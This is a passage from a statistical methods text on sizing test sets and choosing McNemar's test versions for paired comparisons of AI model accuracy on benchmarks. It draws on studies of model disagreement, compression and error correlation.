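Benchmarks usually have more than 100 items. Kotawala simulated comparisons on 500 items for models with accuracies from 50 to 90 percent and various degrees of correlation, setting the true difference each time so that the closed formula predicted 80 percent power. Median power was 79 percent for the asymptotic test, the mid-p test and a paired bootstrap, which redraws the test items with replacement many times and declares a difference if the middle 95 percent of the resulting accuracy differences excludes zero. The exact conditional and corrected tests had median power of 76 percent. In their worst settings, these two fell about 10 points short of the 80 percent target, and the other three fell 5 to 6 points short. All five had false-alarm rates within 1.1 points of 5 percent, so the exact conditional test is much less conservative here than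 on Fagerland and colleagues' small samples. Kotawala did not include the exact unconditional test.

A rough calculation gives a similar loss. The corrected test closely tracks the exact one, and its subtraction lowers z by 1/√(b + c). Near 80 percent power, the normal curve converts a small drop in z into a loss of power at a rate of 0.28, so

$$\text{power lost} \approx \frac{0.28}{\sqrt{nd}}$$

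The exact test loses about 2.8 points of power with 100 expected discordant items and 1.4 points with 400. Recovering this power takes about 2/|Δ| extra items, whatever the disagreement rate, or 100 more items to detect a 2-point difference and 200 more to detect a 1-point difference. For differences of 15 and 25 points, the rule gives 13 and 8 extra pairs, and Fagerland and colleagues found 10 and 7. In the example with 10 percent disagreement and a 2-point difference, the required size rises from 1,960 to about 2,060 items, which is a small increase if items are easy to obtain.

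Even on a large benchmark, the versions can lead to different conclusions when a result is close to the significance threshold. Kotawala reports that the language models gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B differ by 0.46 points on the 10,042 items of HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark. The asymptotic p-value is 0.049 and the exact one is 0.054. The gap and the p-value imply roughly 550 discordant items, so a small sample doesn't explain the disagreement. Of the seven pairs of models Kotawala examined that were within 2 points of each other, this was the only one on which the versions disagreed. Someone who picks the version after seeing both p-values can choose the conclusion, so it's best to fix the version before running the comparison.

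### Why small counts matter

With m discordant items, the smallest possible two-sided exact p-value is 2 × (1/2)^m, which occurs when all m favor the same model. This is 0.0625 for five items and 0.031 for six, so an exact two-sided test at the 0.05 level needs at least six discordant items to reach significance. With exactly six, all of them must favor the same model. Each item that favors the other model increases the number needed. The table shows how many items only the new model must get right to reach significance, given the number that only the old model gets right.

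| Items only the old model gets right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic | 4 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| Mid-p | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| Exact conditional | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| Continuity-corrected | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |

Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, describes how this minimum limits power in a small evaluation of AI agents. The study compared controllers, which are programs that decide when to sample a language model again and replace its answer, with the plain model on 60 tasks from each of two benchmarks. Suppose a controller fixes 5 percent of tasks and breaks none, a one-directional gain of 5 points. It will fix three of the 60 tasks on average, but the exact test needs six for a significant result. The power is the chance of fixing six or more, which is 7.9 percent. Reaching 80 percent power would take 157 tasks. For a one-directional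 gain of 10 points, power at 60 tasks is 56 percent, and reaching 80 percent would take 78 tasks.

These figures change a great deal with another version of the test. The results below are for 60 tasks and use the same binomial calculation, with the minimum for each version. The last column is the false-alarm rate for two equally accurate models that disagree on 5 percent of tasks.

| Version | Discordant items needed, all one way | Power, 5-point gain | Power, 10-point gain | False-alarm rate |
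|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic | 4 | 35% | 86% | 3.0% |
| Mid-p | 5 | 18% | 73% | 0.9% |
| Exact conditional or corrected | 6 | 7.9% | 56% | 0.2% |

With 60 tasks and 5 percent disagreement, the exact test gives a false positive in about one of every 500 comparisons, although the researcher was willing to accept one in 20.

In the 60-task design, the smallest observed gap that can be significant is 10 points, or six tasks. Sethi calls this the minimum detectable effect, but the true gain has to be about 13 points for the exact test to reach 80 percent power. Sethi also overstates the problem by describing true effects below 10 points as unreachable. A controller with a true gain of 5 points will occasionally fix six tasks by luck, which is where the 7.9 percent comes from.

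A different limit in Sethi's study is absolute. On the 60 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, the plain model made only four mistakes. A controller that never changes a correct answer can improve at most four outcomes, and a split of 4 to 0 has an exact p-value of 0.125, so even a perfect controller could not have reached significance. Sethi advises counting the baseline's errors before running the experiment, and redesigning it if there are fewer errors than the number of discordant items required for significance. This check takes almost no effort and applies to any change that can only repair errors.

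The choice of version matters here too. The asymptotic p-value for a 4-to-0 split is 0.046, so a perfect controller's result would have been significant under that version. But this is no reason to switch to it, because four discordant pairs would all go the same way one time in eight if there were no real difference.

This split occurred on Sethi's other benchmark, a simulated household in which the agent types commands. One controller, which samples two candidate actions and goes up to four when they disagree, solved four more tasks than the plain model and lost none. Sethi's bootstrap interval for the gain ran from 1.7 to 13.3 points, although the exact p-value for the same data is 0.125. For such small counts, the bootstrap is as lenient as the asymptotic test. A random redraw of the 60 tasks misses all four changed tasks only 1.6 percent of the time. The interval cuts off 2.5 percent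 at each end, so it excludes zero for any 4-to-0 result on 60 tasks. With three changed tasks, a redraw misses them all 4.6 percent of the time, and the interval would include zero. Sethi treats the gain as a hypothesis for a larger replication, which seems right.

### Whether the exact test's guarantee is worth its cost

The reason to choose the exact conditional test is that its false-alarm rate can't exceed 5 percent, whatever the accuracies of the two models and however many items are discordant. The mid-p test has no such guarantee. It performed excellently in Fagerland and colleagues' scenarios, but those included at most 100 pairs, and the results don't prove that its false-alarm rate stays within 5 percent in other cases.

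The exact test's guarantee also holds separately for every number of discordant items, a property the mid-p test lacks. When eight items are discordant, a 7-to-1 split is significant under the mid-p test, and fair coins produce a split at least that lopsided 7.0 percent of the time. When seven are discordant, only a 7-to-0 split is significant, and its probability is 1.6 percent. The mid-p test's overall false-alarm rate stays below 5 percent because low rates at some numbers of discordant items offset high rates at others. The asymptotic test varies more, with a false-alarm rate of 12.5 percent when four items are discordant and zero when there are fewer.

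How much the exact test's extra protection against false alarms matters depends on whether the comparison is being planned or has already been run. Someone planning a comparison doesn't know how many items will be discordant, so the relevant false-alarm rate is the average over the possible numbers. The mid-p test controls that rate almost as well as the exact test and has more power. Someone looking at a finished table knows the number of discordant items. If there are four and all favor the new model, the chance that two equally accurate models would split them that unevenly is 12.5 percent. That chance is the same even if most pairs of equally accurate models would have disagreed on fewer items and produced no significant result.

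The mid-p test is a sensible default for planning because it is as easy to calculate as the exact test and needs only one or two more pairs than the asymptotic test in Fagerland and colleagues' table. The exact test is the better choice when a false claim of improvement would have serious consequences, or when a result depends on fewer than about ten discordant items and a sceptical reader will want to check it by hand. It loses little power on a benchmark with several hundred discordant items, where the asymptotic test is also fine. The continuity-corrected test has little to recommend it now that software can calculate exact probabilities, since its power is as low as the exact test's and it does not guarantee control of the type I error rate.

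### Estimating power by simulation

Simulation can estimate the power of any of these versions without a separate formula for each. Card and colleagues recommend a general procedure: generate many artificial data sets from the assumed effect, run the planned test on each, and count how often it finds the effect. For McNemar's test this becomes:

```
choose n, Δ, d, α, the version of the test, and the number of runs r
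p_new = (d + Δ) / 2
p_old = (d − Δ) / 2
hits = 0
repeat r times:
    sort n items at random into three groups:
        only new model right (probability p_new)
        only old model right (probability p_old)
        models agree         (probability 1 − d)
    b, c = sizes of the first two groups
    p_value = chosen version of McNemar's test on b and c
    if p_value ≤ α and b − c has the same sign as Δ:
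        hits = hits + 1
power = hits / r
```

The check on the sign excludes significant results that favor the worse model. With r runs, the estimated power has a standard error of √(power × (1 − power)/r). At 80 percent power, this is 1.3 percentage points for 1,000 runs and 0.4 for 10,000. The simulation is quick because each run needs only two random counts and one p-value. If the researcher also records the observed difference in each significant run, the same simulation gives the exaggeration factor, which a later section covers.

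The procedure fixes the number of items but lets the number of discordant items vary from run to run. With 500 items and 10 percent disagreement, the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 6.7, so most runs have between 37 and 63. Holding the number at its average can give a badly wrong answer when that average is small. Suppose a controller has a 5 percent chance of fixing each of 120 tasks and breaks none, so the expected number of discordant items is six. With exactly six, all in the same direction, the exact test always rejects, so the calculated power would be 100 percent. The true power is 56 percent, because that is how often six or more tasks change.

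The same averaging can be done without random numbers. The documentation of SAS calculates the power of the exact test as a weighted sum over every possible number of discordant items:

$$\text{power} = \sum_{m=0}^{n} P(b+c=m)\;P(\text{significant}\mid b+c=m)$$

Here b + c follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability d. The second factor rises and falls as m grows, because the number of wins needed for significance must be a whole number. With 50 discordant items, the exact test needs a split of at least 33 to 17, and its power is 24 percent if the new model wins 60 percent of discordant items on average. With 51 discordant items, 33 to 18 is enough, and the power rises to nearly 30 percent. With 53, it falls to about 22 percent. Averaging over m smooths out these changes, so the power at any single value of m is a poor guide for planning.

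### The 500-item example

For the earlier example of two models that agree on 90 percent of items and differ by 2 points, Card and colleagues' simulation gave slightly lower power than the closed formula. The weighted sum shows how much of the gap comes from the version of the test:

| Test set | Closed formula | Asymptotic test | Exact conditional test | Card and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
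| 500 items | 29% | 29% | 25% | about 25% |
| 2,000 items | 81% | 81% | 79% | nearly 80% |

So the formula is accurate for the asymptotic test, and the exact test accounts for the whole difference. The continuity-corrected test would give almost the same power, because it rejects nearly the same splits as the exact test, so we can't tell from the simulated power alone which of the two was used. The README for the code that Card and colleagues released doesn't include the version of the test, but it lists the Python package statsmodels among the requirements. That package's McNemar function runs the exact test by default, so the exact test is the more likely explanation.

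The formula is less reliable for Card and colleagues' variant with 97.5 percent agreement on 500 items, where only about 12 or 13 items are likely to be discordant. It gives 81 percent power, but the asymptotic test has about 86 percent and the exact test about 80 percent. The test set is large enough for either test, but their power differs more than it does with 90 percent agreement on 2,000 items, where about 200 are discordant.

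Card and colleagues used a different version, the exact unconditional test, to estimate what existing benchmarks can detect. They used a function in the R package MESS, whose author, Ekstrom, warns in the documentation that this method is very slow for large n. For the largest test set, with 390,965 items, they used the normal approximation instead. At that size, the versions give indistinguishable results.

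Software defaults differ, so it is easy to plan with one version of the test and analyse with another. The MESS function uses the normal approximation by default, while the R simulation tool *p_mcnemar.test* applies the continuity correction. The documentation of the Python function *mcnemar*, in the machine-learning library mlxtend, describes the corrected test as more commonly used today. A researcher who plans with the MESS default and analyses with the statsmodels default will have less power than planned, by about 4 percentage points in the 500-item example. Setting the version explicitly in both the power calculation and the analysis avoids this.

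## Estimating how often the two models will agree

The required test-set size depends on the disagreement rate d, which is unknown until both models have answered the test. Lachenbruch (2003) identified this obstacle in a reply to other Stata users: "we don't know how many discordant pairs there will be". The required size is proportional to d, so a planner who guesses half the true value ends up with half the items needed.

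Card and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate d. A researcher who can run both models should measure d on validation data, which are labelled items outside the test set. Otherwise, they can predict d from the results of past models, or use a default value if they have no relevant results.

### Measuring it on validation data

This method needs both models' answers to the same validation items, and it works only if those items resemble the test items. Card and colleagues checked it on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, using agreement rates that the test's makers supplied for every pair of leaderboard models on both validation and test data. They dropped six submissions that scored below 50 percent, about what a model gets by always declining to answer. They also dropped one that scored over 20 points higher on validation data than on test data, which suggested that its makers had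 trained it on the validation items. Across the remaining 144 models, validation and test figures correlated at 0.99 for both agreement rates and accuracy differences. Pairs with low agreement on validation data tended to agree slightly more on test data, so planning from their validation figures would give a test set a little larger than necessary.

The correlation is that high partly because the 144 models included both weak and strong systems, and a pair that is far apart on one sample will be far apart on another. Card and colleagues' second check is closer to what a planner does. They compared each submission with the best earlier one and used the validation results to calculate the power of the comparison on the test set. Of 143 submissions, 19 had at least 80 percent power, and 14 of those 19 (74 percent) were significantly better on the test set, compared with only 3 of the other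 124.

If all 19 had exactly 80 percent power, 14 or fewer successes would happen about a third of the time, so the result fits the prediction. But 80 percent was the minimum, and some of the 19 presumably had more, so the validation figures may have been slightly optimistic. That would be unsurprising, because picking the submissions with the largest validation gains also picks the ones that were lucky on the validation items. This selection effect biases the accuracy difference more than d.

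Validation data also gives a more precise estimate of d than of the accuracy difference Δ. The relative standard error of d is roughly one over the square root of the number of discordant items. If two models disagree on 100 of 1,000 validation items, d is between about 8 and 12 percent, and the required size is uncertain by about a fifth either way. On the same 1,000 items, an estimated accuracy difference of 2 points would be uncertain by 2 points either way. It therefore makes sense to estimate d from validation data even when the sample is too small to estimate Δ well.

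The agreement estimate has to use the same grading as the final test. If a grader misreads one model's correct answers, it creates discordant items that don't reflect ability. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's output, and the model's accuracy on GSM8K went from 23.2 to 56.6 percent. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that an early grader that looked for the first letter of an answer had misjudged one wordy model's accuracy by 26 points. Both models also have to answer the same items. Singh found public leaderboard runs in which a model and its compressed version had answered different sets of items, so no paired comparison was possible, although the two scores looked comparable.

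Without validation data, a researcher can estimate how often the models will disagree from the first few hundred test items, by counting the discordant ones without checking which model got each one right. If the models are equally accurate, the count doesn't help predict which one got more of those items right, so the exact conditional test keeps its false-alarm rate when the researcher uses the count to adjust the size of the test set. Medical statisticians call this blinded sample size re-estimation.

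### Predicting it from past models

If the researcher can't run the old model, past comparisons on the same benchmark can show how agreement usually varies with accuracy. Card and colleagues did this in 2020 for GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. They obtained the test-set predictions of ten high-performing models on the six tasks with two possible answers. Ten models make 45 pairs, so the six tasks gave 270 pairs. The regression was

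$$P_a = 0.4142 + 0.5819\,p_{\text{lower}} - 0.4662\,\Delta$$

where p_lower is the accuracy of the weaker model. It explained 97 percent of the variation in agreement (R² = 0.97). For two models of nearly equal accuracy, the equation says that d is a little over 0.58 times the error rate.

MRPC, one of the six tasks, asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. It has 1,725 test items, and the best model in May 2020 had 92.0 percent accuracy. To find the minimum detectable effect over that model, begin by ignoring the last term:

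- Agreement is 0.4142 + 0.5819 × 0.920 = 0.9495, so d is 5.05 percent and the MDE is 2.80 × √(0.0505/1725), or 1.52 points.
- A new model that is 1.52 points better lowers the predicted agreement by 0.4662 × 0.0152, which raises d to 5.75 percent and the MDE to 1.62 points.
- Another round gives d = 5.80 percent and leaves the MDE at 1.62 points.

Card and colleagues also got 1.62 points for MRPC, using the exact unconditional test. At that difference, the models would disagree on about 100 items, and the new model would be right on 64 of them.

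It is best to use the coefficients with all four decimals. Card and colleagues also print the equation with two (0.41, 0.58 and 0.47), but d is one minus the agreement, which is small enough for the rounding to matter. For a pair at 97.2 percent accuracy, the best score on the sentiment task SST-2 at the time, the full coefficients give a d of 2.0 percent and the rounded ones give 2.6 percent, which raises the number of items by 30 percent.

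The prediction is less reliable than its R² of 0.97 suggests, because the 270 pairs come from only ten models and much of the fit comes from large differences in accuracy between tasks. The equation also doesn't carry over to other benchmarks. Card and colleagues fitted a second one to 14 successive improvements on SQuAD 2.0, with an R² of 0.94. For two models at 90.7 percent accuracy, the SQuAD equation gives a d of 2.8 percent and the GLUE equation gives 5.8 percent, so using the wrong one would about halve or double the estimated test set size. Card and colleagues warn that a good linear fit may not hold for every data set.

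### Matching answers and matching correctness

Card and colleagues did not have the correct answers for the GLUE test sets, so they counted how often two models gave the same answer. When there are only two possible answers, this is the same as counting how often both models are right or both are wrong, because if their answers differ, exactly one is right.

With three or more possible answers, the models can choose different wrong answers to the same item. McNemar's test counts such an item as agreement, while a comparison of answers counts it as disagreement. The rate of differing answers therefore equals d plus the share of items on which this happens.

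How much larger depends on how often the two models give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this for 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42 percent of the time on average, compared with the 13 percent expected from random guessing among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, the figure was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent expected from random guessing.

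In Kotawala's analysis of MMLU-Pro, exactly one of Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz is right on 26 percent of questions, and both are wrong on 24.5 percent. If their wrong answers coincide 42 percent of the time, the models give different answers on about 40 percent of questions. Using 40 percent in the formula instead of 26 would make the test set about 50 percent larger than necessary. The error is smaller on tests where models usually choose the same wrong option. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. At that rate, the two models above would give different answers on 29 percent of questions.

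Using the rate at which the two models' answers differ is conservative, but when the correct answers are available, it is better to count how often exactly one model is right.

### With no data at all

Lachenbruch proposed a default in a 1992 paper on clinical trials. He calculated sample sizes for three levels of disagreement: the smallest and largest that the two expected accuracies allow (the bounds on d derived earlier), and the value halfway between them. In 2003 he said that his proposal "isn't the last word" on the problem.

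If both models are right more than half the time, d is at least Δ and at most 2 − p_A − p_B. The midpoint of this range is the weaker model's error rate, which is the default assumption for d. For models at 90 and 88 percent accuracy, the default d is 12 percent, and detecting the 2-point difference takes about 2,350 items.

The MDE varies widely around the midpoint. For MRPC, Card and colleagues give 1.91 points at the midpoint, 0.45 at the smallest disagreement and 2.48 at the largest. The smallest disagreement requires the new model to get right everything that the old one does, which hardly ever happens, so 0.45 is useful only as a floor. If this floor exceeds the largest improvement the researcher can hope for, the test set is too small whatever d turns out to be.

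Card and colleagues find that the midpoint gives results very close to their regression's. On MRPC the MDEs do look close, at 1.91 points with the midpoint and 1.62 with the regression. But the midpoint d of 8.0 percent is 38 percent higher than the regression's 5.8 percent, so detecting any given difference requires 38 percent more items.

The midpoint is also more pessimistic on harder tests. For two models of accuracy p, it corresponds to a correlation of 1 − 1/(2p) between their right-or-wrong scores. This is 0.44 at 90 percent accuracy, 0.29 at 70 percent and zero at 50 percent, which would mean the models' errors are unrelated. Real models share errors on hard tests too, so the midpoint is a cautious estimate when accuracy is near one half.

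Rufibach's *Sample size for McNemar test* provides the method as an R function, which Card and colleagues used. Users may miss that the default power is 90 percent and that the function labels the largest of its three sample sizes as the minimum. For accuracies of 80 and 90 percent, the size labelled as the minimum is about 315 and the one labelled as the maximum is about 105.

### What recent measurements show

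Recent studies of language models offer better defaults than a midpoint between two extremes. The largest is Singh's atlas of 1,707 comparisons, each between a model and a quantized version of it on one task. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. The models range from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. Even these closely related pairs disagree on a median of 12.0 percent of items, and the middle half of the comparisons lie between 6.4 and 22.5 percent.

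The disagreement rate varies a lot between benchmarks. The median is 14.0 percent on MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge, 7.7 percent on GSM8K, and 4.8 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Singh points out that GPQA is the harder test, so difficulty does not determine how many items a comparison needs. However, the gap between MMLU and GPQA may come from differences in the models compared. GPQA belongs to a later generation of leaderboard tasks, so its figures probably come from the newer part of the atlas, which consists of one vendor's compressed versions of the Llama 3.1 models and has a median disagreement of 4.8 percent. The median is 13.7 percent in the older part, which is mostly volunteers' compressions of 2023 models. MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, and MATH, a set of competition problems, both belong to the later generation, so the gap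 between them (3.4 versus 14.1 percent) is better evidence that the benchmark itself matters.

Similar scores don't predict d either. In 145 of the comparisons, the compressed model had the same accuracy as the original. In 128 of those, the two disagreed on some items, and across all 145 the median disagreement was 7.2 percent. In the most extreme case, compression changed 34 of 198 answers from right to wrong and another 34 from wrong to right. Singh cautions that the atlas records what people chose to publish and can't show how compression behaves in general.

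Comparisons between different models show an even wider spread. Kotawala's nine pairs of neighbours near the top of the MMLU-Pro leaderboard have correlations from 0.45 to 0.99. CalmeRys-78B-Orpo and calme-2.4-rys-78b, two versions from one family, disagree on only 52 of 12,032 questions (0.4 percent), while three pairs of models from different families disagree on 24 to 26 percent. The test set needed to detect the same difference can therefore be 60 times larger for one pair of neighbours than for another.

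The names and makers of two models are an imperfect guide to which case applies. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, and agreed even more often overall. The researchers know of no publicly stated link between the two models.

The same study found that more accurate models share more errors, even when they come from different companies and have different architectures. Its regression predicts that, when both models are wrong, two models each one standard deviation above average accuracy will choose the same wrong option more often than two average models. The difference is 13.5 points on the 71-model leaderboard and 5 points on the 349-model leaderboard. Coming from the same company adds 2 to 7 points. These figures cover only questions that both models get wrong, so they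 don't translate directly into d. Still, this finding and the higher accuracy of newer models are both reasons to expect that a d measured on older, weaker models will be somewhat too high for their successors.

Chen reports correlations between right-or-wrong scores for 15 current frontier models from nine makers, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average correlation between models from different makers is 0.46 on a mixture of four easier tests and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro. It is slightly higher between models from the same maker, at 0.53 and 0.40. The disagreement rate d is approximately 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). Two models from different makers would therefore disagree on about 10 percent of the easier items if both were 90 percent accurate, and on about 16 percent of MMLU-Pro questions if both were 85 percent accurate. These rates are close to the Lachenbruch midpoints of 10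 and 15 percent. The GLUE equation would give 6.2 percent at 90 percent accuracy, and a test set planned with it would be more than a third too small.

Kotawala ran a smaller check in May 2026 on 1,350 MMLU-Pro questions. Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2 differed by 2.8 points, with a correlation of 0.48. Detecting that difference would have required more than 1,350 questions, which implies that the two models disagreed on at least 13 percent of the questions. This is consistent with Chen's average.

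Chen also reports the tetrachoric correlation, but the power formula needs the ordinary correlation between the right-or-wrong marks. The tetrachoric correlation assumes that each mark comes from cutting a hidden, continuous ability at a threshold, and it estimates how closely two such abilities are related. Chen uses it to model how often all the models fail together. It is higher than the ordinary correlation, averaging 0.78 against 0.53 for 67 models on 500 mathematics problems. Using 0.78 in the power formula would give a test set less than half the right size.

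Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model agree more. In *PolyRoute*, Khan and K S (2026) compared systems that read customer messages in 12 languages and choose a department to handle each one. The top five fine-tuned systems, all built from the same multilingual model, disagreed on an average of 3.6 percent of the 322 messages, or about 12. At the paper's significance level of 0.01, the smallest difference the test set can detect is also 3.6 points, so one system would have to be right, and the other wrong, on practically every message where they disagree. Even three training runs of one recipe that differed only in random seed gave different answers on 2.7 percent of messages. Khan and K S treat this as the minimum disagreement between any two separately trained systems.

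The table puts these measurements on one scale. Where a study gives only d or only ρ, the other figure comes from the approximation above.

| Pair of models | Test | Correlation ρ | Disagreement d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, different makers (Chen) | MMLU-Pro | 0.38 | about 16% if both are 85% accurate |
| Frontier models, different makers (Chen) | Four easier tests | 0.46 | about 10% if both are 90% accurate |
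| Open models, different families (Kotawala) | MMLU-Pro | 0.45–0.49 | 24–26% |
| Strong models of 2020 (Card and colleagues) | GLUE, at 92% accuracy | about 0.66 | 5% |
| Fine-tuned from one model (Khan and K S) | PolyRoute | about 0.6 | 3.6% |
| Original and compressed (Singh) | MMLU | about 0.7 | 14% |
| Original and compressed (Singh) | GPQA | about 0.9 | 4.8% |
| Versions of one family (Kotawala) | MMLU-Pro | 0.92–0.99 | 0.4–3.0% |

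The correlation depends mainly on how closely related the models are. A reasonable starting point is 0.4 to 0.5 for models from different makers and about 0.6 for separately trained versions of one model. Values of 0.9 and above are common among closely related models, but they make the required test set so small that a planner should rely on them only after measuring the correlation for the pair being compared.

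### How much the guess matters

Because any estimate of d may be wrong, the planner should repeat the calculation for a range of plausible values. Suppose the old model is 88 percent accurate, the new one should reach 90 percent, and the planner expects a correlation of 0.6 but can't exclude 0.4 or 0.8. The last column gives the power with 1,549 items if the true correlation is the one in that row.

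| Correlation ρ | Disagreement d | Required size N* | Power with 1,549 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11.8% | 2,314 | 63% |
| 0.6 | 7.9% | 1,549 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 4.0% | 783 | 98% |

If the models agree more often than expected, the researcher has paid for about 770 unnecessary items, but if they agree less often, the comparison has a 37 percent chance of missing a real improvement. When items are cheap, it is best to plan for the largest plausible d.

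To test how much this uncertainty affects conclusions about real leaderboards, Kotawala shifted every estimated correlation up and down by 0.10. A comparison counts as unresolved if the test set is smaller than the size required to detect the observed gap. Of 40 comparisons between smaller open models, 11 were unresolved at the estimated correlations and between 9 and 12 after the shifts. Of the nine MMLU-Pro pairs, 4 were unresolved before the shifts and between 2 and 4 after. All the comparisons that changed status had gaps of 4 points or less. One was between gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on HellaSwag, where the gap was 0.46 points. Detecting it requires 20,255 items at the estimated correlation of 0.81 but about 9,600 at 0.91, and HellaSwag has 10,042.

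The overall picture on those leaderboards is therefore stable, but shifting the correlation by 0.10 changes the required test set size by a much larger proportion for some pairs than for others. In the table's example, the shift changes the required size by about 380 items whatever the starting correlation. That is about a quarter of the 1,549 items needed at a correlation of 0.6, and about half of the 783 needed at 0.8. For closely related models, halving and doubling d is more informative.

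If the test set already exists, the same check applies to the minimum detectable effect (MDE), which is less sensitive to d because it grows with the square root of d. With 2,000 items, the MDE in the example is 1.3 points at a correlation of 0.8, 1.8 points at 0.6 and 2.2 points at 0.4. If d is uncertain by a factor of three, the MDE is uncertain by a factor of 1.7.

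## Choosing the accuracy difference, the significance level and the target power

After estimating the disagreement rate d, a planner still has to choose the accuracy difference Δ, the significance level α and the power. Δ has the largest effect on the required test-set size, because halving it quadruples the number of items.

### The smallest difference that matters, or the expected one

A planner can set Δ to the smallest difference that would change a decision, or to the difference they expect to find. Suppose a company might replace a model that answers 500,000 requests a year. Each wrong answer costs $6 and the switch would cost $30,000. A 1-point gain would prevent 5,000 wrong answers a year, so it is the smallest gain that would recover the cost within a year. The engineers expect a gain of 3 points. Suppose also that the models would disagree on 8 percent of items with a 1-point difference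 and on 9 percent with a 3-point difference. Then 80 percent power requires 6,277 items if Δ is 1 point and 783 if Δ is 3 points.

On 783 items, an observed gain has to reach about 2 points to be significant. The test would miss a true gain of 2 points, worth $60,000 a year, about half the time, and a true gain of 1 point about five times in six. The psychologist Lakens (2017) points out that planning for an expected effect always sets a minimum size for a significant result. That minimum is 70 percent of the planned difference at 80 percent power and 60 percent at 90 percent power. Lakens argues that readers can assume the planner considered anything smaller too small to be interesting, unless the planner says otherwise.

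The main reason to use the smallest difference that matters is that the true difference is unknown. Lakens, in *Sample Size Justification*, calls this choice the strongest basis for a sample size, because the planner then knows the risk of missing an effect that matters, whatever the true effect is. The argument for using the expected difference instead is cost, since it makes little sense to pay for 6,277 items if a gain below 2 points is very unlikely.

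Medical statisticians have argued over the same choice. Cook, Julious and colleagues (2018), in *DELTA² guidance on choosing the target difference*, advise that a definitive clinical trial should aim to detect a difference that matters to at least one group, such as patients or doctors. The target can be larger than the smallest such difference if the larger one is realistic. They also report the view that the target should always be both important and realistic. If the company's engineers expected a gain of only half a point, they would need more than 24,000 items to detect it, and the gain would not justify the switch.

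The company can compromise if it expects a gain well above the smallest that matters. If the true gain is 3 points, about 1,750 items give an 80 percent chance of showing that it exceeds 1 point. The company would check whether the whole confidence interval for the gain lies above 1 point, because McNemar's test only tests for a difference from zero. *Simulation-Based Power Analyses for the Smallest Effect Size of Interest* warns that planning for the smallest difference that matters can still give inconclusive results. If the true gain is exactly 1 point, a test on 6,277 items will probably show that it isn't zero, but the observed gain will be below 1 point half the time.

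The planner should choose the smallest difference that matters before seeing any results. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark that measures how sensitive language model judges are to prompt wording, treats changes of less than 0.02 in its score as not practically meaningful. It discloses that this threshold was set after the first judge's results, so readers can give it less weight.

Sometimes the largest practical test set is too small to detect the difference that matters. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, raised the number of paired cases in its test of refusals from 30 to 50, because 30 could reveal only flagrant one-sidedness. Even with 50 pairs, about 30 must be discordant for the test to detect a 3-to-1 split. The protocol therefore describes the test as able to detect only strong asymmetries.

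### Predicting the gain from past results

A planner who wants the expected difference can look at how much earlier models improved. Card and colleagues did this in 2020 for the GLUE tasks. They labelled 119 accuracy comparisons in 14 papers, left out comparisons with baselines that weren't the best available, and fitted a regression to 61 observations. It predicts the gain from the previous best accuracy and the task:

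$$\text{gain} = 24.34 - 0.264 \times \text{previous best} + \text{task adjustment}$$

In the regression, each extra percentage point of baseline accuracy lowers the predicted gain by about a quarter of a point. For MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the regression predicts a gain of 3.2 points over a model with 80 percent accuracy and 0.6 points over one with 90 percent. The regression had an R² of 0.69. A separate regression for SQuAD 2.0, fitted to 14 successive improvements, had an R² of 0.67.

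Card and colleagues compared the predicted next gain with the average gain among earlier results that claimed a new best score:

| Task | Best accuracy, May 2020 | Predicted next gain (points) | Average earlier gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 92.0% | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 97.2% | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 91.7% | 1.11 | 3.89 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 90.7% | 0.53 | 2.23 |
| WNLI | 94.5% | −1.17 | 1.72 |

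The averages are higher because they include large early gains over weak baselines, such as that of Google's BERT in 2018, so they are a poor guide to the size of the next gain.

The predictions are also too rough to plan with. The regression's typical error is 1.3 points, which is larger than any of the predicted gains in the table. The negative gain for WNLI comes from extending a straight line to accuracies where it no longer fits. On MRPC, detecting the average earlier gain of 0.63 points would take more than 10,000 items, and detecting the predicted gain of 0.03 points would take several million. The regression is more useful for showing that gains shrink as accuracy rises than for choosing Δ.

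### Why published and pilot gains mislead

Published gains tend to be too large because researchers mostly publish improvements, and a small test set produces a significant improvement only when the observed gain is large. In the earlier example of 500 items, 10 percent disagreement and a true difference of 2 points, no gain below 2.8 points is significant. Someone who took a published gain of 2.8 points at face value would plan for about 1,020 items, but a test on that many items has only 52 percent power to detect the true difference of 2 points. Lakens gives an example from psychology in which a researcher would plan for 17 participants per condition based on the published result, but 73 after correcting it for publication bias.

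A small pilot avoids publication bias, but its estimate is very noisy. With the same two models, a pilot on 200 items has a standard error of 2.2 points, so it could easily show a gain of 4 points or no gain. Planning from an observed gain of 4 points leads to a test set of about 490 items, which has 29 percent power to detect the true gain.

Researchers also tend to drop an idea when the pilot gain is small, which Lakens calls follow-up bias. Suppose the researcher continues only if the pilot gain implies a test set of 2,000 items or fewer. In this example, the observed gain must then be at least 2 points, so every test set is at best just large enough. These follow-up tests average about 40 percent power, although the researcher planned each for 80 percent.

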